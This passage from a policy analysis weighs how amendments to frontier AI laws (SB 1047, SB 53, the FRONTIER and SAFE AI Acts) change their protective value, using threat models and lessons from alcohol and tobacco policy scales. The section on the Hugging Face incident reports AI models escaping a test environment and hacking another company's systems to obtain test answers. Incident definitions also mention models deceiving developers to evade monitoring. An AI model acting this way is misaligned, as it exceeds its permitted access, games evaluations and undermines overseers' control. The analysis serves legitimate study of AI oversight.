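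Under the old definition, a model qualified if it met either of two conditions:

- Its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer had used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

The new definition covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices. The amendment added the cost test and deleted the only condition based on what a model could do.

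Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change "severely weakens" it. He cited a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before passing $100 million, or about 2.9 × 10²⁶ if the price halved. The old definition would have become broader over time because it fixed the required performance at the 2024 level, which smaller and smaller models would have reached as training methods improved.

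The reply was that the new test spared models that posed little danger. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argued that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might turn out to be harmless. In five years, testing them rigorously might make no sense when models 10 to 1,000 times larger existed. Testing them all could also overwhelm the regulator.

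Mowshowitz accepted part of this argument. He expected the largest models to cost far more than $100 million soon, so the exempt ones would be behind the frontier. He also pointed out that the old bill had an exemption for models no more capable than ones known to be safe. The cost test would therefore have saved their developers little more than paperwork. But the Assembly committee's amendments later removed that exemption, so sparing harmless models depended more on the thresholds.

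Whether the change was severe depends on where the danger comes from. The next table compares two invented distributions of expected harm over the life of the law.

| Source of expected harm | Danger spread out | Danger concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 60% | 94% |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations but cheaper | 10% | 2% |
| Smaller models that meet the old performance test | 20% | 3% |
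| All other models | 10% | 1% |
| Coverage under the old definition | 90% | 99% |
| Coverage under the new definition | 60% | 94% |
| Share of the law's value kept | 67% | 95% |

The concentrated version was probably closer to the truth for the first year or two, when few companies could afford to train a dangerous model. The spread-out version becomes more plausible with time. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon becomes cheaper to train, and it remains just as dangerous after better models exist unless defences have improved too. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore stronger for a law meant to last ten years than for one the legislature would rewrite in two.

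A power to update the definition could have limited the damage. The committee's amendments let a state body change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million test. If the state body had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, a model trained for $20 million would still have been exempt. The final text kept this arrangement.

Opponents thought the cost test conceded little. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* said the July text changes the threshold to $100 million "but does little else", and still predicted that developers would leave California.

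### Catastrophe, incident and deployment

How a law defines harm also affects what it covers. In the three states, a single incident has to reach the threshold to count as a catastrophe. Twenty separate attacks that each did $100 million in damage would cost $2 billion in total, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold. SB 1047 set its threshold at $500 million and added up the damage from a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

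The state definitions also count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to find software flaws but directed the attack itself, the attack probably wouldn't count. The FRONTIER Act added "cyber" to the list of weapons for which a model's assistance counts, which already included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If human-directed attacks made up a quarter of expected harm, this addition could raise coverage from 60% to 85%.

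Some changes to a definition add less than they appear to. MultiState notes that New York lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 deaths or serious injuries when it amended the RAISE Act. The change adds only incidents with between 50 and 100 victims, which probably account for little of the expected harm if the worst catastrophes would affect thousands.

The definition of an incident determines which warnings the authorities receive. In the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the theft of a covered model's parameters was a reportable incident in itself, unless the model was exempt. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required companies to report only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. A company that didn't know who had stolen its model, or why, might have decided it had nothing to report. Narrow definitions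 of harm left similar gaps in American hospitals' records.

The FRONTIER Act would have required no such proof for a theft or a loss of control. It would also have counted a model's deception of its developer as an incident if the model did this to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such reports can arrive before anyone is hurt, while there is still time to prevent a worse incident.

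The FRONTIER Act defined "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company that used a new model only to write its own software would not have deployed it.

Some duties still cover harm during internal use. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. The FRONTIER Act also required a developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. But duties that begin with deployment, such as the states' requirement to publish a transparency report before releasing a model, do not apply while the model stays inside the company.

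In other bills, internal use triggers requirements. SB 1047 would have required a risk assessment before a developer used a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The groups cited incidents in which developers had lost control of unreleased models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

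How much value a law loses by excluding internal use depends on how many duties rely on the definition being changed. Suppose unreleased models cause 30% of expected harm, and duties triggered by deployment carry 40% of the law's weight. If "deployment" stops including internal use, those duties lose 30% of their value and the law loses 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Removing internal use from the definition of catastrophic risk would be worse, because more duties depend on that definition and each would lose the same 30%.

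### How much a delay costs

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. The FRONTIER Act gave developers a year before they had to publish frameworks and undergo compliance audits. The loss from either delay depends on when the harm would have occurred. The table shows how much of a law's value remains over a three-year period, assuming the duties are equally effective whenever they apply.

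| Pattern of risk over three years | Kept after a 12-month delay | Kept after an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67% | 50% |
| Doubles every year | 86% | 74% |
| Halves every year | 43% | 26% |
| Peaks in the second year (20%, 60% and 20% of harm in successive years) | 80% | 50% |

A delay removes a smaller share of the law's value when risk rises steadily, because most of the harm comes late. The six months between the two start dates remove 30 percentage points of that value if risk peaks in the second year, but only 12 if it doubles every year.

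The share of a law's value lost to a delay also depends on the period measured. Over ten years of constant risk, an 18-month delay removes only 15% of the value. Three years may be a more realistic period for AI, because new models could make a law obsolete or lead the legislature to replace it.

A delay also sacrifices less risk reduction if another law already requires the same precautions. MultiState points out that developers will have complied with California's law for a year before New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. New York's delay therefore loses only the extra protection its law would have provided during that year.

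The SAFE AI Act would provide some protection during its first 18 months, because the Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost immediately, according to Hashim and colleagues. If that power alone were worth a fifth of the full law, and risk were constant, the law would keep 60% of its three-year value instead of 50%. A fifth may be optimistic, because the government evaluators who could warn the Secretary about a dangerous model might not yet be in place.

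Some delay may be unavoidable, since the government has to write standards and hire those evaluators. If the duties started after 12 months but were only half as effective for the first six, the law would keep 58% of its value, compared with 50% if they started in month 18. Both figures assume constant risk and no emergency power. The early start would be worthwhile even though the first evaluations would be poor, unless rushed evaluations gave officials false confidence in dangerous models.

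The table probably understates the risk added by delaying one part of the SAFE AI Act, the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Eighteen months of unrestricted growth would leave more capable models in use when the limits began, so the delay would increase the risk in later months as well. Companies might also speed up their work to finish before the start date.

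## How weights change with the threat model

A test before release can catch a model that would help criminals, but it comes too late if the model has already done damage inside the company that built it. The value of a testing requirement therefore depends on the threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm, by what steps, and at what stage of a model's life. Two analysts who agree about what every provision does can still weight the provisions differently because they are worried about different threats.

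### Adding up a provision's effects

Let hₜ be the share of total expected harm that comes from threat t, and eᵢₜ the fraction of that threat's harm that provision i prevents. The provision's swing, as a share of all expected harm, is

aᵢ = h₁eᵢ₁ + h₂eᵢ₂ + … (one term for each threat)

As before, dividing this swing by the sum of all the provisions' swings gives the provision's weight.

In an invented example, a law prevents 30% of the harm from misuse and 10% of the harm from loss of control. Its testing duty accounts for 9 of the 30 points and 1 of the 10. If each threat causes half of all expected harm, testing prevents 5% of the total and the whole law prevents 20%, so testing's weight is 25%. If misuse causes a tenth of the harm and loss of control causes the rest, testing's weight falls to 15%.

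A threat that no provision affects doesn't change the weights, however large it is, because it doesn't make one provision more valuable than another. It does lower the share of all harm that the law prevents.

### Four threats and seven duties

Misuse by outsiders begins when a criminal uses a released model in an attack. Loss of control can begin much earlier, if a model acts against the intentions of staff who are testing it or using it for their own work. In a theft, a state or criminal group copies a model's parameters and runs it where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Present harms include discrimination, for example when an employer's AI system rejects applicants from certain groups. They are usually many small injuries rather than one catastrophe.

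The table shows how each of the seven duties could act on these threats.

| Duty | Misuse after release | Loss of control in internal use | Theft | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Commits the developer to safeguards | Helps if it covers internal use | Commits the developer to protections | Little if limited to catastrophes |
| Pre-release testing | Finds dangerous abilities before criminals can use them | Often too late | Shows how much protection a model needs | Helps if it includes tests for bias |
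| Third-party audit | Checks tests and safeguards | Lets outsiders examine unreleased models | Checks security | Helps if it covers bias |
| Incident reporting | Warns others after an early attack | Can reveal smaller failures first | Tells authorities that a copy is loose | Depends on the definition of an incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Adds to what outsiders can see | Protects the people most likely to notice | Can expose poor security | Can expose known bias |
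| Security | Stops tampering with safeguards | Helps if it includes containment | Acts directly | Almost none |
| Release block | Keeps the model from criminals | None while the model stays inside | Almost none | Helps if bias is a ground for blocking |

Many of these entries depend on how the provision is drafted. SB 53 requires safety frameworks to describe the cybersecurity protections for unreleased models' parameters, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But LawAI points out in its proposed amendments to the law that developers must report a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. California might therefore learn that a model was stolen only after someone had used it to hurt people.

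Using a model internally does not trigger SB 53's transparency reports. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, usually every three months. LawAI objects that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

For present harms, how a law defines harm matters more than which duties it imposes. Most of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought that audits and incident reports could reduce bias as well as catastrophic risk. The three state laws target catastrophes, so these duties do little about discrimination. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes some breaches of fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission gives large-scale discrimination in recruitment and credit scoring as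 examples, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

### Two illustrative sets of weights

The weights below are illustrative judgements and do not come from a survey. They assume that the duties are well drafted, enforced and independent of each other.

| Duty | Misuse after release | Loss of control in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 10% | 15% |
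| Pre-release testing | 30% | 10% |
| Third-party audit | 15% | 25% |
| Incident reporting | 10% | 15% |
| Whistleblower protection | 5% | 20% |
| Security | 10% | 10% |
| Release block | 20% | 5% |

Testing and the release block get half the weight against misuse because they act just before criminals could get the model. Whistleblower protection gets little because customers and independent researchers can study a released model themselves. They can't study an unreleased one, so audits and whistleblower protection get 45% of the weight against loss of control. Testing still gets 10% there because some developers would run the required tests early, before using the model widely themselves.

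Now suppose one bill loses testing and the release block, while another loses the audit and whistleblower protection:

| Deleted duties | Clause count | Retention, misuse weights | Retention, loss-of-control weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and release block | 71% | 50% | 85% |
| Audit and whistleblower protection | 71% | 80% | 55% |

Each bill keeps five of its seven duties. The second keeps more of its risk reduction if the danger is misuse, and the first keeps more if the danger is loss of control, so a legislator can't judge which bill lost less protection without choosing a threat.

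### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking abilities. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure those abilities fully. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, became publicly available that month. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that the incident was driven mainly by an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

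Neither a release block nor a duty to test before release would have covered that internal model. The harm occurred during a test, and more testing can add to the risk from loss of control if developers run dangerous tests without adequate containment. A security duty might have helped, but only if it required the company to contain its models as well as protect them from theft.

Incident reporting could have helped earlier. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. If companies had to disclose such incidents promptly, one developer's near miss could lead the others to improve their containment.

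But the state laws may not require this. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a California official told legislators the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may not know whether an incident meets that test until someone investigates, and prompting an investigation is one of the main purposes of a report.

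SB 53's reporting duty should therefore get less than the 15% in the loss-of-control column. LawAI would strengthen the duty by requiring reports of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. LawAI would also extend it to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the main model in the incident exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends including near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

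OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office. But Bastians and Herbosch think GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for the EU reporting duty, since it is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to purely internal models. OpenAI might not have reported the same escape by the prototype alone.

The incident also gives some support for weighting audits heavily. OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate, but on restricted terms. Pho reports that the investigation covered 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity much earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. An audit mandate could have given them wider access, but an annual audit that only checked paperwork would probably have found less than the voluntary investigation did.

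Whistleblower protection is harder to judge. Employees were in the best position to see the warning signs, but it is unclear whether better protection would have led anyone to report them.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in defending the bill, and a law can cover an incident without preventing it. Older laws may also provide some deterrence. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards, as Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. If companies expect such lawsuits, a new containment duty will add less deterrence.

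One incident can show which duties could have affected it, but not how much harm each would prevent over many years. This incident injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited.

### Estimating each threat's share of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, is the most detailed recent source for threat shares. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to answer questions about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

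For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

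Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, and all 24 were still at least 5%. Here are the results for some of the risks closest to those that frontier AI laws target:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
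| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

An analyst can't add these numbers together. Eighteen chances of at least 10% would add up to at least 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The study did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it describes the outcomes as probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition partly causes the other risks by encouraging developers to release unsafe models.

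The analyst can still make a rough comparison by picking two categories that overlap less. Weapons and cyberattacks can stand for misuse, and conflicting goals for loss of control. Neither match is exact, because the first category includes weapons built by states and the second includes models already released. With chances of 21% and 17%, misuse would make up 55% of the combined risk. If the analyst mixes the two sets of weights in that proportion, the bill keeps 66% of its value without testing and the release block, and 69% without audits and whistleblower protection.

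That gap is too small to settle which bill is better. The study's 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28%. At 15%, with the other estimate unchanged, the ranking reverses. It also reverses if a loss-of-control catastrophe does twice as much damage on average as a misuse catastrophe, and the bills then keep 72% and 65%. The survey results don't rule this out, because the top category ranges from a million deaths to human extinction.

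The experts may also have overestimated the risks. The study notes that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. If every estimate were double what it should be, the threat shares would stay the same. But each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with, so the shares would be wrong if specialists in one field exaggerated more than those in another. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed some of their views about loss of control.

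The study can help to estimate h, but e has to come from elsewhere because the study treated the mitigations as a package. In the scenario with mitigations, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were about 9 points lower for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 points lower for conflicting goals. But the organisers kept the description of mitigations short, so experts may have imagined different policies, and larger risks could fall by more points.

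### When experts disagree about the threats

A single decision-maker who is unsure about the threats can mix the sets of weights, because expected harm is an average over possibilities. Each threat's weights should count in proportion to its share of the harm that the law would prevent, which may differ from its share of all harm. In the earlier example, misuse and loss of control cause equal harm, but the law prevents 30% of the first and 10% of the second, so misuse weights should make up three-quarters of the mixture. The two bills then keep 59% and 74%, whereas an even mixture would wrongly give both 67.5%.

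Mixing is less helpful when the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing, since it hides the disagreement just as averaging experts' weights does. The Delphi experts disagreed most about severity at the extremes, including how likely catastrophes are, and those harms matter most here. For a divided audience, analysts should report each set separately and say where the ranking changes. With these two sets, it changes when misuse accounts for half of the harm the full law would prevent, so readers only have to decide whether they think the share is higher or lower than that.

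A legislator who has to act before the dispute is settled can look for provisions that do well under both sets of weights. The audit is the best single choice, with at least 15% of the weight under either set, provided that auditors can examine internal models. If the legislator can save two duties, the best pair is testing and the audit, which together have 45% of the weight against misuse and 35% against loss of control. No other pair has more than 30% under its less favourable set. Testing alone has only 10% of the weight against loss of control, but the audit makes up for this. Legislators should therefore compare packages of provisions rather than only the scores of individual duties.

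This approach accounts only for the threats the analyst included. Security has 10% of the weight in both sets, so it looks like a reasonable duty to give up. But its overall weight would double to 20% if theft accounted for a fifth of the harm the law could prevent and security provided 60% of the protection against theft.

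## How much the choice of weights changes the answer

Estimating a weight for each provision may be unnecessary. Psychologists found in the 1970s that adding up scores with equal weights often predicts an outcome about as well as using weights fitted to data. If the same were true of AI laws, an analyst could count the lost provisions instead of relying on causal models and expert panels.

### Why equal weights often predict well

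In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared several ways of combining the same information in five studies. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. In three others, the task was to predict graduate students' grades or ratings. In the last, people learned to value ellipses by their size, shape and shade. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the truth.

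| What people predicted | Judges | Judges' weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
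| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The "judges' weights" are those that best reproduced each judge's own predictions. On average they did no better than random weights with the correct signs, and equal weights beat them in all five studies. This weakens the case for drawing weights from experts. Dawes inferred the weights from people's predictions, so a panel that answers careful questions about swings might do better, but nobody has shown that it would for AI laws.

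There is also too little data to fit the weights. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they reliably predict better than equal weights. Fitting weights for a bill with ten provisions would therefore take 150 to 200 laws with measured results, but only four jurisdictions have enacted a frontier AI law.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights work best when the components rise and fall together. A student with high test scores usually has good grades too, so most sensible weightings put the same students near the top. The choice of weights would likewise matter less for AI laws if legislatures that keep one provision tend to keep the others.

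Suppose that, across many bills, every provision's retention varies equally and every pair of provisions has the same correlation, ρ. If S is the sum of the squared weights, the correlation between clause count and weighted retention is the square root of

[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n] / [S + ρ(1 − S)]

The ten-provision bill used earlier, with weights from 30% down to 2%, has an S of 0.183. The result depends heavily on ρ:

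| Correlation between provisions | Correlation between clause count and weighted retention |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

Counting provisions ranks bills almost perfectly when some legislatures keep most provisions and others lose most of them, but it does much worse when legislatures give up some provisions to keep others.

In American alcohol law, some provisions changed much more than others. Nelson, Xuan and colleagues scored how fully the states had implemented 29 policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *Patterns of change in implementation of state alcohol control policies* (2015). Between 1999 and 2011, the average for the most effective general policies barely changed, from 0.366 to 0.375, while the average for less effective ones rose from 0.287 to 0.427. The effective policies included alcohol taxes and limits on the density of shops and bars,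 according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *More effective alcohol policies ignored while less effective passed into law* (2014). An index that weighted the two groups equally would have risen by 7.5 points out of 100, while one that gave the effective group four-fifths of the weight would have risen by 3.5 points.

The true weights must also not be too unequal. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that equal weights lose little accuracy on average when the true coefficients all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which makes the largest at most three times the smallest. In the ten-provision bill, the heaviest provision has 15 times the weight of the lightest.

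Equal weighting also works only if someone has chosen sensible components. Wainer tells analysts to discard predictors that have little influence or whose direction is unclear, then add up the rest. A clause count skips this step, so it includes SB 53's duty to list a model's languages. An analyst who distrusts detailed weights could follow Wainer's advice and count only the provisions that plausibly matter. In the ten-provision bill, leaving the four lightest provisions out of the count would put retention at 67% after the bill loses its two heaviest. That is closer to the true 45% than the full count's 80%, but still 22 points too high.

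Finally, these results concern many cases, where errors can average out, which can't happen when someone is judging a single bill. If lobbyists have targeted that bill's most heavily weighted clauses, the count will be too high, even if it ranks many other bills well.

### The alcohol and tobacco scales

Public health researchers have weighted laws for two decades, and for alcohol laws they have compared the results with how much people drink. Naimi, Blanchette and colleagues (2014) collected data on 29 policies in the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2000 to 2010 for *A new scale of the U.S. alcohol policy environment*. Ten experts had nominated policies and rated their efficacy, according to *An alcohol policy scale to characterize the alcohol policy environment*. The researchers combined the policies in five ways, one of them unweighted, and used each state's scores to predict the share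 of adults who binge drank the following year.

States with higher scores had less binge drinking under all five methods. Adding ratings for efficacy and implementation gave the best fit, and the score then explained 31% of the variation in binge drinking. So weighting helped, but the 31% doesn't show by how much. Part of the gain may also have come from the implementation ratings, which measure how strong a state's version of a policy is and so correspond to r in this report, not to the weight.

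A later study suggests that expert weights added little. Silver, Macinko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the relationship between binge drinking rates and a replicable measure*, built a score without an expert panel. They gave points for features of each law, such as its penalties and exemptions, and averaged 18 categories equally. In survey data on almost two million adults, a score ten points higher was associated with 9% lower odds of binge drinking. Xuan, Blanchette and colleagues had found a similar association using the expert-weighted scale in *The alcohol policy environment and policy subgroups as predictors of binge drinking*. The comparison is indirect because the two teams used somewhat different statistical models. It also doesn't show how well a simple count of clauses would work, since the points reflected each law's strength.

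But the two scores often disagreed about individual states. Their correlation in 2009 was only 0.66. When Silver and colleagues divided the states into fifths by each score, ten states moved two fifths up or down between the scores and another two moved three. Differences in coding probably explain some of this. Even so, two scores can predict drinking across the country about equally well but support opposite conclusions about a single state, and the same could happen with a single AI bill.

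*The Tobacco Control Scale* (Joossens and Raw, 2006) compares policies in 30 European countries using expert weights that nobody has tested in this way. Joossens and Raw would have liked to base the weights on each policy's effect, but found the research too imprecise. Instead, a panel of ten experts, including Joossens, divided 100 points, mainly by email: 30 for cigarette prices, 22 for smoke-free places, 15 for spending on information campaigns, 13 for advertising bans, and 10 each for health warnings and treatment.

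Ireland came first with 74 points and the United Kingdom second with 73. Ireland scored 21 of the 22 points for smoke-free places and the UK scored one, but the UK had full marks for prices, spending and treatment. If each of the six policies had counted equally, the UK would have led by 75 to 72, and Romania would have replaced Luxembourg in last place. The broad ranking would have changed little, with the same four countries still in the top four places.

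In *The Tobacco Control Scale as a research tool*, Feliu, Fernández and colleagues (2020) reviewed 32 studies that used the scale. Several linked higher scores to less smoking or more quitting, but most covered only a single period, and nobody had formally validated the scale. The reviewers, who include Joossens, still consider it the best measure available. They prefer it to a World Health Organization score that weights six policies equally, partly because some of those policies, such as taxation, have proved more effective than others.

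The tobacco weights have also changed for reasons unrelated to effectiveness. *The Tobacco Control Scale 2025 in Europe* (Joossens, Abbink and Roman, 2026) cut media campaigns from 10 points to 3 because most countries could not supply spending figures and the replacement measure assessed the quality of campaigns rather than their size. It gave 7 points to a new category, minimum ages above 18 for buying tobacco. A country with full marks for campaigns could therefore have lost 7 points without changing any policy. Anyone who revises the weights for an AI law should rescore the old text with the new weights before reporting a decline.

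### What the same test would require for AI laws

The alcohol researchers had about 50 states, a decade of data and a large survey that measured drinking the same way everywhere. An equivalent test for AI would need laws that differ in their provisions, but California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and define incidents identically. Even if each year in each of the four jurisdictions counted as a separate case, it would take 50 years to collect 200 cases.

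Researchers would also do better to compare developers over time, before and after a duty begins to apply to them, than to compare states. Utah's alcohol laws mostly affect drinking in Utah, but a model trained in California can cause harm anywhere, so the harm in a state is weak evidence of how well its AI law works.

They would then need an outcome that happens often enough to measure. Catastrophes are too rare, but thefts of model parameters, escapes from test environments and dangerous flaws left unrepaired might be frequent enough. Someone would have to record these events in the same way whether or not a law required companies to report them, because otherwise a strong reporting duty would appear to increase incidents. The weights estimated from these events could still differ from the weights for catastrophes.

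### Three checks on a verdict

A reader without outcome data can still check whether a verdict depends on the weights. Suppose a committee is considering two amended versions of a bill. Text A only deletes the audit, while Text B keeps the audit but weakens the other four duties. All figures in this example are invented.

| Provision | Kept in Text A | Kept in Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | 0% | 100% |
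| Pre-release testing | 100% | 80% |
| Incident reporting | 100% | 60% |
| Whistleblower protection | 100% | 90% |
| Security | 100% | 50% |
| Clause count | 80% | 76% |

Text A has the higher clause count. The break-even weight is how heavy the audit must be to reverse that verdict. Let x be the audit's weight, and suppose the other four provisions share the rest equally. Text B keeps an average of 70% of those four, so

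Text A: W = 1 − x

Text B: W = x + 0.7(1 − x)

The two are equal when x, the audit's share of the law's worth, is 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%. The clause count treats the audit as worth 20%, so the verdict reverses if the audit is only slightly heavier than average. A reader only has to decide whether the audit is worth more than 23% of the law, not exactly how much it is worth.

The answer also depends on how the other four provisions divide the remaining weight. If whistleblower protection had all of it, the audit's break-even weight would be 9%, and if security had all of it, 33%. Text A is better whenever the audit's weight is below 9%, and Text B whenever it is above 33%. Between those figures, either text could be better, depending on the weights of the other provisions.

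A second check is to sample at random from all possible sets of weights. Dawes drew 10,000 random sets for each of his studies. Sets that sum to one can be drawn evenly by taking a random number between 0 and 1 for each provision, finding minus its natural logarithm, and dividing each result by the total. Text A comes out ahead in 64% of such sets. This method gives every set equal plausibility, including those that give the audit almost no weight, so the result does not mean there is a 64% chance that Text A is better.

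The check is more useful if the reader can rule out some sets of weights. If the reader is sure only that the audit is the heaviest of the five provisions, Text B wins in more than 99% of the remaining sets. If the reader is sure it isn't, Text A wins in about 80%. Experts may agree on which provision matters most even if they can't agree on exact weights.

Sometimes no weights are necessary. One text dominates another if it is at least as strong on every provision and stronger on at least one. Neither Text A nor Text B dominates the other, but Text A would dominate a Text C that deleted the audit and weakened reporting. A draft always dominates a version of it that only deletes or weakens useful duties, so dominance shows that such a version is weaker but not by how much.

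Dominance helps explain a well-known success for equal weights. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risk of injury, so two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one in both respects, and the city adopted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

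All three checks assume that every provision reduces risk, but a slow approval process or a clause that overrides state laws might not. They also assume that the weights can be added together, so they don't suit provisions that depend heavily on each other.

### False precision and motivated weighting

Critics of weighting can fairly object that a figure such as "63% retained" looks like a measurement when it is partly guesswork. Analysts can answer this by publishing ranges. If the audit's weight is between 15% and 35% and the other duties share the rest equally, Text A keeps between 65% and 85% of the draft's value and Text B between 74.5% and 80.5%. The texts can still be compared even though these ranges overlap, because Text A's figure falls and Text B's rises as the audit's weight increases. Text A is 10.5 points ahead when the weight is 15% and 15.5 points behind when it is 35%, so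 analysts should also publish the range of the difference and the break-even weight.

A clause count is no less precise, but nobody has to defend its 20% for the audit because nobody writes the figure down.

Motivated weighting is harder to prevent. An analyst who wants to condemn Text A can raise the audit's weight from 20% to 30% after seeing that the committee deleted it, and few readers would find either figure absurd. One safeguard is to set the weights before anyone knows the final text. When a bill is introduced, the analyst would publish a dated list of its provisions, a range for each weight and the rules for scoring a weakened clause. The analyst would then apply these unchanged to the final text.

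Bias could still enter through r, which nobody can score until the amendments appear, so the analyst could ask people who haven't seen the weights to score it. Circumstances can also change while a bill is pending, as they did when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An analyst who revises the weights in response should publish results with both sets, so that readers can see how much the revision changed the verdict.

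Setting weights early doesn't make them neutral, because companies and advocates know from the start which clauses they want to keep. *Developing an alcohol policy assessment toolkit*, a study of alcohol policy in the western Pacific, addressed a similar problem by scoring 16 policy topics under four weighting schemes. One gave the topics weights of 1, 2 or 3 according to their effectiveness, another used 1, 3 and 5, and a third weighted them all equally. The fourth gave each area its own weights, using a technique that normally finds the weights most favorable to each case. The researchers wanted to stop any area from rejecting the results because a scheme was unfairly harsh. An analyst could invite a bill's sponsor and its critics to submit their own weights. If one text keeps less of the draft's value even under its sponsor's weights, the sponsor can't blame the weighting.

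## The EU AI Act's general-purpose model rules reassessed

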